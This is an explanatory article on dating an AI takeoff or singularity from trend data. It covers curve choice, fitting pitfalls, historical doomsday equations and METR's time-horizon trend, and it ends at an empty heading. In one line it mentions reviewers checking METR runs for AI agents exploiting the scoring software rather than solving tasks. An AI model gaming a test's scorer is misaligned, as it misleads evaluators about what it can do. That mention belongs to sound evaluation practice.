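# Forecasting an AI takeoff or singularity date from trend data: how indicators, curves and combinations of series set the answer

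## How a date is read from a trend

Trend extrapolation means measuring a quantity repeatedly, fitting a curve to the measurements and extending the curve into the future. Forecasters use it to predict when events in artificial intelligence will happen. The largest of these events is a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the AI research.

Trend extrapolation is one of several forecasting methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, also list expert surveys, prediction markets and models that estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. They credit trend extrapolation with using observable data but fault it for assuming continuity, which leaves it unable to predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

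### Takeoff and singularity

The idea behind a takeoff is a feedback loop in which better AI systems do better research and produce still better systems. In Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, human effort drives progress at first, then AI automates more and more of the work until it does almost all of it. The "suddenness" of the change is the number of months or years this transition takes.

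To get a date from that description, forecasters have to turn it into a measurable event, and they have done so in different ways. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of milestones. The first is an "automated coder", which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. A later one is a system that makes human AI researchers obsolete, and the last is superintelligence.

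METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, asked forecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in an earlier six-year period. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. The question comes closest to one that could be checked against a data series, but METR still found signs that participants had understood it in different ways.

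Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress in finite time. People who fit curves to trends mostly use the word more narrowly, to mean that the modelled quantity has a vertical asymptote, so it rises without limit as a particular date approaches. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses this definition.

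A fitted curve can give two kinds of date. A threshold date is when the curve crosses a level that the forecaster has chosen to stand for takeoff. Any curve that rises far enough has one, but the forecaster has to defend the level. A pole date is when the curve goes to infinity. It needs no chosen level, because the curve passes every level on the way up, but only some curves have a pole. A forecaster who insists on such a curve has assumed from the start that there is a date to find.

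The AI Futures Project gives a simple example of a threshold date. In late 2025 the revenue of the leading AI companies was around $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this method some weight but points out that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people). *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, gives a pole date of 2034, when its curve goes to infinity.

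Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg endorses an interpretation from physics, in which a pole signals an abrupt change of regime that the model leaves out. The real process must depart from the curve before the pole, either because something new takes over or because growth runs into a limit. The pole date is therefore an upper bound on how long the fitted curve can hold.

### What forecasters measure

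Forecasters call a quantity of this kind an indicator, and there are seven main families.

- **Benchmark scores** give the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sarma and colleagues trace a rise from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024.
- **Task length**, or time horizon, is the length of job, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
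- **Capability indices** condense a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.
- **Compute** is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues.
- **Spending** is what developers pay for that calculation and the buildings around it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's outlay at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.
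- **Revenue** is what customers pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers it to any benchmark because it is the hardest to game.
- **Measures of AI's help to research** record how much more AI developers get done with AI than without it.

Only the last family measures the feedback loop directly. Sarma and colleagues call this measure the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and say that the laboratories are best placed to track it, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs. The other six families are proxies, and their different natural limits affect what kind of curve can sensibly be fitted to them. For example, a benchmark score stops at 100%, while a time horizon has no obvious ceiling.

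### Four curves

In the formulas below, x is the indicator and t is time.

**The straight line**, x = a + bt, adds the same amount b every year. Its percentage growth falls as the level rises, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

**The exponential**, x = a·e^(rt), grows by the same percentage every year. It doubles every 0.693/r years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2) and is finite at every date.

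**The hyperbola**, x = k/(t_s − t), goes to infinity as t approaches its pole, t_s, because the denominator shrinks to zero. Its percentage growth rate is 1/(t_s − t), which equals x/k, so the rate rises in proportion to the level. Each time x doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too and the next doubling takes half as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into the finite time before t_s.

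**The S-curve**, x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), has a ceiling K. It starts out almost exactly like an exponential, is steepest at its inflection point (time m, when x is half of K), and then flattens. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains that epidemics follow this shape because they eventually run out of people to infect. Early data contain very little information about K, so it is hard to predict when the curve will level off.

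The first three belong to one family, in which x changes at a rate proportional to x^p. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers the cases: p = 0 gives the line, p = 1 the exponential, and any p above 1 a curve with a pole (p = 2 gives exactly the hyperbola above). A feedback loop has increasing returns, and p is above 1, when doubling the capability of AI more than doubles the speed at which it improves.

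Rising growth rates alone do not establish that a trend has a pole date. Growth is superexponential whenever each doubling takes less time than the one before. In this family of equations, all such growth leads to a pole, but many other superexponential curves stay finite at every date. For example, an indicator that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would eventually overtake any exponential but never reach infinity.

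### Least squares

Each formula has unknown constants, such as a and b for the line or k and t_s for the hyperbola. The usual way to choose them is least squares, which finds the curve of that type with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between the curve and the data points. Squaring keeps gaps above and below the curve from canceling out and makes large gaps count most.

The fit depends on the scale used to measure the gaps between the curve and the data. Suppose a curve gives 2 where the data point is 4, and 200 where the data point is 400. The curve is too low by a factor of two in both places, but the squared gaps are 4 and 40,000, so the latest and largest values in a fast-growing series almost entirely determine the fit. Taking logarithms first makes the two gaps equal.

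METR fits an exponential trend to the logarithms of its time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the raw values of the same data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They offered this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. Their curve also proved fragile, since the next model released after their analysis departed from it.

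Least squares finds the best-fitting line or the best-fitting hyperbola, but it does not determine which type of curve to use, and a short series often leaves that choice open. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested them on later data. Three of the measures showed acceleration, but several accelerating curves did well on each of the three, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

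### One series, several dates

A hypothetical series stands at 10 today and is currently growing at 69.3% a year, or 6.93 units a year. If the percentage rate stays the same and compounds continuously, the series doubles every year. A threshold of 80 is three doublings away.

The line rises 6.93 units a year, so it takes about 10.1 years to climb the 70 units from 10 to 80. The exponential doubles every year, so it reaches 80 after three doublings, or 3 years. The hyperbola k/(t_s − t) has a growth rate of 1/(t_s − t). Setting this equal to today's rate of 0.693 puts the pole 1/0.693 = 1.44 years from now and makes k equal to 14.4. The curve reaches 80 when 14.4/80 = 0.18 years remain before the pole, which is about 1.26 years from now.

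An S-curve also requires an assumption about its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, the curve crosses the threshold after 4.65 years, but a curve with the same level and growth today and a ceiling of 60 never reaches it.

| Curve | Years from 10 to 20 | From 20 to 40 | From 40 to 80 | Crosses 80 after | Pole after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.44 | 2.89 | 5.77 | 10.1 years | none |
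| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 2.33 | 4.65 years | none |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 years | none |
| Hyperbola | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.26 years | 1.44 years |

Today's level and today's growth are identical in every row, so the assumed curve alone makes the difference.

The curve also determines how much the threshold matters. Raising the threshold from 80 to 800 moves the forecast date from 10 to 114 years away for a line, from 3 to 6.3 years away for an exponential, and by only two months for a hyperbola.

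Working forecasts are just as sensitive to a single assumption. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The other choices behind a date

A forecaster chooses an indicator, a scale, a curve, a threshold and, when there is more than one series, a rule for combining the series.

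The choice of indicator determines how fast the trend grows. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes five years. Todd puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies at an annualised eightfold in 2026, which would produce the same increase in 3.3 years.

The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of a trend. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so the same programs' odds have improved exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about AI, where progress looks like a gentle line on a capability index and a steep exponential on time horizons. A forecaster who calls a trend exponential therefore has to say what the vertical axis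 measures.

The rule for combining series can affect the date as much as the choice of indicator or curve. Suppose two exponentials both stand at 10 today, one doubling every year and the other every three and a third years. The first reaches a threshold of 80 in 3 years and the second in 10. Averaging the two dates gives 6.5 years, but averaging the series first gives about 3.8, because the faster series soon makes up most of the average. A forecaster who thinks takeoff requires both series to reach the threshold should say 10 years, or 3 if either is enough.

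## Fitting a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date

Forecasters who fit a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date usually justify the choice by the mechanism behind the data. If output feeds its own growth, more output means faster percentage growth. An exponential can't capture that feedback because its percentage growth is constant. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* applies this argument to the feedback loop in AI research.

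Economics has the most developed version of the argument. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy adds 4 units to each input in the next generation, raising it from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Output therefore multiplies by 4 in the first generation, by 9 in the second and by 49 in the third.

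Technology drives the acceleration because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one can use a given drill or field. In the economist Robert Solow's standard growth models, growth doesn't explode because technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. When Roodman let output influence every input, steady growth almost never occurred, so on this view constant growth needs a special explanation. Explosion was possible even if new ideas kept getting harder to find.

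### Deriving the pole

The family of curves in the previous section had x changing at a rate proportional to x^p, with a pole whenever p is above 1. Writing p as 1 + B separates out the feedback:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+B)

Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^B, so B sets how strongly the level feeds back into growth. To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side:

x^(−1−B) dx = a dt

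Integrating both sides gives −x^(−B)/B = at + constant. As x grows, the left side climbs towards zero, while the right side rises at a steady pace and so must reach zero at some finite time. Calling that time t_s fixes the constant:

x^(−B) = aB(t_s − t), and therefore x = [aB(t_s − t)]^(−1/B)

x is proportional to (t_s − t)^(−1/B), where B is the strength of the feedback. B = 1 gives the plain hyperbola 1/(t_s − t), and B = 0.5 gives 1/(t_s − t)². When feedback is strong, 1/B is small, and the curve stays low until shortly before t_s.

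The growth rate at time t is 1/(B(t_s − t)), so the pole lies 1/(B × growth rate) years ahead. For the series in the previous section, which grows at 69.3% a year, that is 1.44 years if B is 1, 2.9 years if B is 0.5 and 14.4 years if B is 0.1. A forecaster therefore cannot date the pole from the current level and growth rate without also knowing B, which depends on how the growth rate has changed. A short, noisy series gives a poor estimate of that change.

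Any B above zero, however small, produces a pole, but only if the growth rate rises as a power of the level. If it rises only with the logarithm of the level, the solution is a double exponential, which accelerates forever but is finite at every date. Roodman points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the essay, that a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee behaves this way.

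### The population doomsday of 1960

The best-known pole date came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published a paper in *Science* in November 1960 called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually modelled populations with S-curves, because crowded animals compete for food. The three argued that humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years and got

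N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the plain hyperbola. It missed the data by about 7% on average, and the date had an error range of 5.5 years either way. By the authors' reckoning, Napoleon could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Roodman suspects that the authors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants to match it.

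The date has passed, with the population a little above 8 billion. The formula predicted the population well for decades, then failed in two stages. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2026 | just over 8 | 480 |

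Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) puts the start of the slowdown at about 1963, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The two dates are compatible because the population was above the curve when growth began to slow. In 1987, almost twenty years after growth peaked, Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". A forecaster who checked only the population level would have thought the hyperbola still fit long after the feedback behind it had weakened.

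After that the gap widened quickly, because a hyperbola's growth rate keeps rising. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times that the formula implied: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Instead, as Cohen told Gibbs, people chose to have fewer children, and the equation had no term for that choice.

Von Foerster may have expected the forecast to fail. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the 1960 paper with von Foerster and reports that he aimed to show that extrapolation breaks down in systems that regulate themselves, and to urge people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by lowering the birth rate.

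The date was also less certain than its error range suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of the equation, in which a curve that reaches infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the data reasonably well. That is a looser standard than least squares, but it shows that a later date with a higher exponent gives nearly the same curve over the past.

### World output and a pole around mid-century

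In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) extended the method to world output and stock-market indices. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and took the agreement between the series as a sign that one process drives them all.

Their simplest fits gave later dates: 2078 for population, 2067 for the S&P stock index and 2068 for the Dow Jones. The two physicists warned that such fits are "highly degenerate", meaning many combinations of constants fit the data almost equally well. They therefore added a wave to the curve, with peaks that get closer together as the pole approaches. For population, this gave a best date of 2056 and a second solution of 2079. A more elaborate curve of the same type gave 2053 for the Dow.

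The ten-year margin comes from refitting the population curve to eight versions of the data, most of which leave out a few points at the beginning or the end. Seven versions gave similar dates, but the eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a significantly different one, and Johansen and Sornette left it out of the range. Yet that version comes closest to a forecasting test, because the curve is fitted without the most recent data. All three of the simpler fits also fall outside 2042–2062, so the choice of curve moved the date by more than the stated error.

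Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their pole. They argued that friction and finite size round off every real singularity, so the slowdown could mean that humanity had already entered the transition. Singularities do behave this way in physics, but the argument makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because both acceleration and deceleration count in its favour. It also makes the date less informative, because the change of regime may begin most of a century before the pole.

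To treat the randomness of history more rigorously, Roodman added random shocks to the feedback equation, so that plagues or early inventions can move a takeoff by centuries. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In some simulated histories output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from actual 2019 output, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

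That tiny probability holds only if the model is right. Roodman's range covers random shocks and uncertainty about the constants, but not uncertainty about the form of the equation. To check the form, Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to a given date and compared its forecast with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so 19th-century growth was much faster than earlier history implied. The last four observations, all since 1990, were low. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* finds no effect of the Industrial Revolution on a hyperbola fitted to world output, which is hard to reconcile with Roodman's three high results. But the paper also finds a recent shortfall, with world output departing from its hyperbola around 1950.

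The formula for the growth rate shows roughly how large that shortfall is. With B at 0.55 and a pole in 2047, the world economy should have been growing by about 6.7% a year in 2020, but it had taken 19 years to double, which is less than 4% a year. Unless growth speeds up soon, the pole will move to a later date.

Roodman expects output to stay finite, though it could become enormous, because the time innovations take to spread is enough on its own to prevent an infinity. In a simulation that let growth use up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. He therefore treats the infinity in the fitted curve as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could rise or fall sharply, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a rise.

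### Five AI series and a shared pole

The data on population and world output span centuries. Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fits the same kind of curve to five AI series that cover only a few years. Pedersen calls the project "unhinged" and ends the post with a countdown to the millisecond, but explains the method unusually openly, including the step that the date depends on.

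Pedersen first rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and then fitted

y = k/(t_s − t) + c

to each. Every series has its own k and c, because a test score and a price have no common unit, but all five share one pole, t_s. For any proposed date, finding the best k and c is ordinary straight-line regression, so a computer can simply try one date after another.

The obvious next step is to choose the date with the smallest total squared error across the five series. Pedersen found that this pushed the pole to infinity, or in practice to the last date that the search allowed. Expanding the formula shows why. Let u be the time since the middle of the data and T the time from there to the pole. Then

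k/(T − u) = k/T + ku/T² + ku²/T³ + …

Setting k = mT² and letting c absorb the constant term leaves mu + mu²/T and smaller terms. The first term is a straight line with slope m, and the second bends it upward by an amount that shrinks as T grows. With five years of data and a pole a century away, the bend at either end of the data is about 1% of the total rise. A hyperbola with a very distant pole is therefore a straight line for practical purposes.

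A rising hyperbola can bend only upwards. If a series is straight, or flattens as MMLU scores do near their ceiling, the best-fitting hyperbola has no bend, which puts its pole infinitely far away. Four of the five series were straight or flattening, and together they outweighed the fifth.

Pedersen then changed the rule. For each series separately, the program calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, at every possible pole date. A series counted towards the forecast only if its R² peaked at some finite date instead of continuing to rise as the pole moved further away. The only series that qualified was the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI models without anyone having designed them. The peak in its R² gave the date in 2034.

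Pedersen also recalculated the date with each series left out in turn, a check that any forecast from several series needs.

| Series | Finite peak in R²? | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU scores | No | None |
| Tokens (units of text) per dollar, as a logarithm | No | None |
| Time between major model releases, inverted | No | None |
| Papers on "emergent" behaviour, past 12 months | Yes | Date jumps to the edge of the search range |
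| Share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot | No | None |

The Copilot series has only two data points, so a curve with two free constants can pass exactly through both, whatever date it reaches infinity. The MMLU series contained three wrong scores. Pedersen corrected them, reran the fit and got the same date to the millisecond.

So the forecast depends entirely on a count of papers, although it appears to combine five indicators. The post acknowledges this and concludes that human excitement is accelerating while the machines improve at a steady rate. It presents the date as when people can no longer keep up with AI, which is different from a takeoff.

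The voting rule has a sensible purpose. A series that follows a straight line contains no information about when a pole might occur, and averaging it with the others would produce a date that fits none of them. But the rule has three faults that would matter in a serious forecast.

Fitting a hyperbola tests for upward curvature, which many curves without a pole also have. Near the middle of the data, an exponential growing at rate r bends just as much as a hyperbola whose pole is 2/r years away. A series that grows steadily by 20% a year will therefore pass the test, with a pole about ten years after the middle of the data. Repeating the fit three years later with a window of the same length will put the pole three years later too. To find evidence of a pole, a forecaster has to show that the hyperbola fits the same series better than an exponential, preferably on later data, as Epoch AI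 did in its comparison of eight curves.

Noise can also produce a peak. If the true trend is a straight line and the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the measured points will bend slightly upwards about half the time, and any upward bend gives R² a peak at some finite date. With four independent series of this kind and no limit on the search range, the probability that at least one has such a peak is about 94%. Limiting the range would exclude the faintest bends, and Pedersen describes the peak in the paper count as clear, so it may well reflect real acceleration. But a forecaster who applies this rule to enough series will nearly always find a date, because the rule excludes every series that is evidence against a pole.

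How the data are prepared also affects which series can contribute to the predicted date. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. That was reasonable, but taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, which removes much of the curvature that the test looks for. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, which rules out a pole before any curve is fitted.

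There is another reason to doubt the series that passed Pedersen's test. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, counted papers that mention large language models and found that an S-curve fitted the running total better than an exponential did. An S-curve also bends upwards in its first half, so a count of papers heading for a plateau could pass the test. This evidence is only suggestive, because Jin and colleagues counted different papers and their S-curve had more constants to adjust. They also model the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, in which the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. Their data are counts of notable systems and papers, which are weak evidence about what the systems can do.

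### Time horizons and a mismatched comparison

Time horizons are a more promising place to look for a pole than paper counts, because they measure capability and have no obvious ceiling. In 2025, soon after METR added the model GPT-5 to its data, a contributor to an online forum fitted the curve

H = C/(t_s − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and q is 1/B in the notation above. The contributor tried several values of q and also calculated how long each curve would take to get from month-long tasks to the pole.

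| q | Feedback B | Pole date | From month-long tasks to the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The first three dates have already passed, and the third fell two days after von Foerster's doomsday. Each step in q moves the pole by six or seven months, and the data did little to settle which q was right. The error kept falling until q reached 40. The contributor nevertheless preferred values of 3 or less, which kept the pole's date early. One reason was that the corresponding exponents in physics are usually close to 1. Another was the assumption that a model able to do month-long tasks would be within a few months of doing tasks of any length.

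The fit's steady improvement up to q = 40 suggests that the data are close to exponential. As q increases and the pole moves away in proportion, (1 − rt/q)^(−q) approaches e^(rt), which has no pole.

The post had reported the opposite, that the hyperbola fitted much better. Another contributor examined the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the original scale. A fit to logarithms can leave large absolute errors in the latest and longest time horizons, so the exponential was bound to look bad on that scale.

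With q = 2, the original comparison gave a total squared error of 0.209 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. When the critic fitted both curves to the original values, the exponential's error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both were fitted to logarithms, where the hyperbola's error rose to about 6.9. The first contributor accepted the correction and added a notice to the post that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far.

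The critic considered an exponential suitable for short-term forecasts of time horizons but advised great caution beyond that. A double exponential fitted the same data almost equally well and implied much faster growth later. An S-curve had a lower error than the exponential, partly because it has two extra constants, and implied much slower growth.

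## Forecasting from one closely relevant series: the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend on its own instead of combining several series. They argue mainly that it is relevant, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which include some of the work that would drive a takeoff. The unit is also easier to interpret than a score of 86% on MMLU, since most people can picture a job that takes a programmer two hours.

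Measuring tasks by how long they take people also puts easy and hard tests on one scale, with no ceiling at 100%. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that forecasters can't predict benchmark scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has built a benchmark hard enough to challenge it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but disagrees with that assessment.

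### From task times to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

METR starts by timing hired professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average and get much the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four attempts, but that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Because the professionals don't know the project beforehand, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour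 task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who already knows the code.

Each model then attempts every task about six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for runs that exploited the scoring instead of solving the task. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in minutes and log is the natural logarithm. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

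Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. On a 512-minute task, its chance of success is 23%.

The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because two constants fix the whole curve. If a model improves only on long tasks, which it rarely completes, its curve gets flatter, and METR (2026) warns that this can lower the model's 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

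A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR takes the models that led the field when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per year. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola through the horizons themselves.

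### How fast the horizon doubles

The first estimate, in March 2025, was that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 to that point.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the one for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same or nearly so, and most of the change came from the tasks. The new set made the trend line steeper by lowering the early points and raising the late ones. For example, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

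The next revision came in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

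| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | latest update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

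Progress since 2023 has clearly been faster than the seven-month trend, but it is much less clear whether it is still speeding up. The latest figure is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days, which is slower than January's estimate for models since 2024, although the two are based on different tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary, expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Developers have been rapidly raising the share of their computing budget that goes to this training, but they can't keep doing so once the share is large. METR's November estimate doesn't yet show a return to a doubling time of seven months.

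### Turning the trend into a date

For an exponential trend, the time until a model reaches a chosen task length is

waiting time = D × log₂(L/H)

where D is the doubling time, H is today's horizon and L is the chosen length. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the highest level that METR considered reliable on its January 2026 tasks.

| Task length | Doublings from 16 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
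|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 37 months | 72 months |

If the forecast instead starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the fast rate gives month-long tasks in July 2027 and year-long tasks in July 2028. The slow rate gives month-long tasks in early 2028 and year-long tasks in early 2030.

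In this formula, if today's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, however far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant thresholds, because it applies to every doubling on the way. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date. For the model with β = 0.6 above, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about 8 months at the fast rate.

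### Which length stands for takeoff

METR's first paper extrapolated to tasks that take a working month. In the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems do tasks that would take humans years. Moving the threshold from a month to a year delays the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 months at the slow rate. No measurement yet links either task length to the speed of AI research.

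Part of the disagreement is about how far research can be divided. METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. If most AI research can be broken into week-long pieces, many copies of a model with a one-week horizon might be enough for a takeoff. But if progress depends on researchers who have built up knowledge of a problem over years, even a one-year horizon could be too short, especially because METR bases task lengths on how long people new to the task take.

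*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues against using a fixed success rate at every task length. People also fail at long tasks, so a model could match them without completing half of the tasks that take a year. The author prefers to compare models with human success rates at each length. This gives a faster trend, with human-level performance estimated for early 2026, or late 2026 if the comparison is with a stronger group of humans. This method avoids the arbitrary 50% threshold, but its result depends heavily on which humans METR tested and how hard they tried.

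Some forecasters no longer define the milestone by task length. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. This definition is much closer to the idea of a takeoff, but forecasters can't tell from a time horizon when AI has met it.

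### How well the estimates hold up

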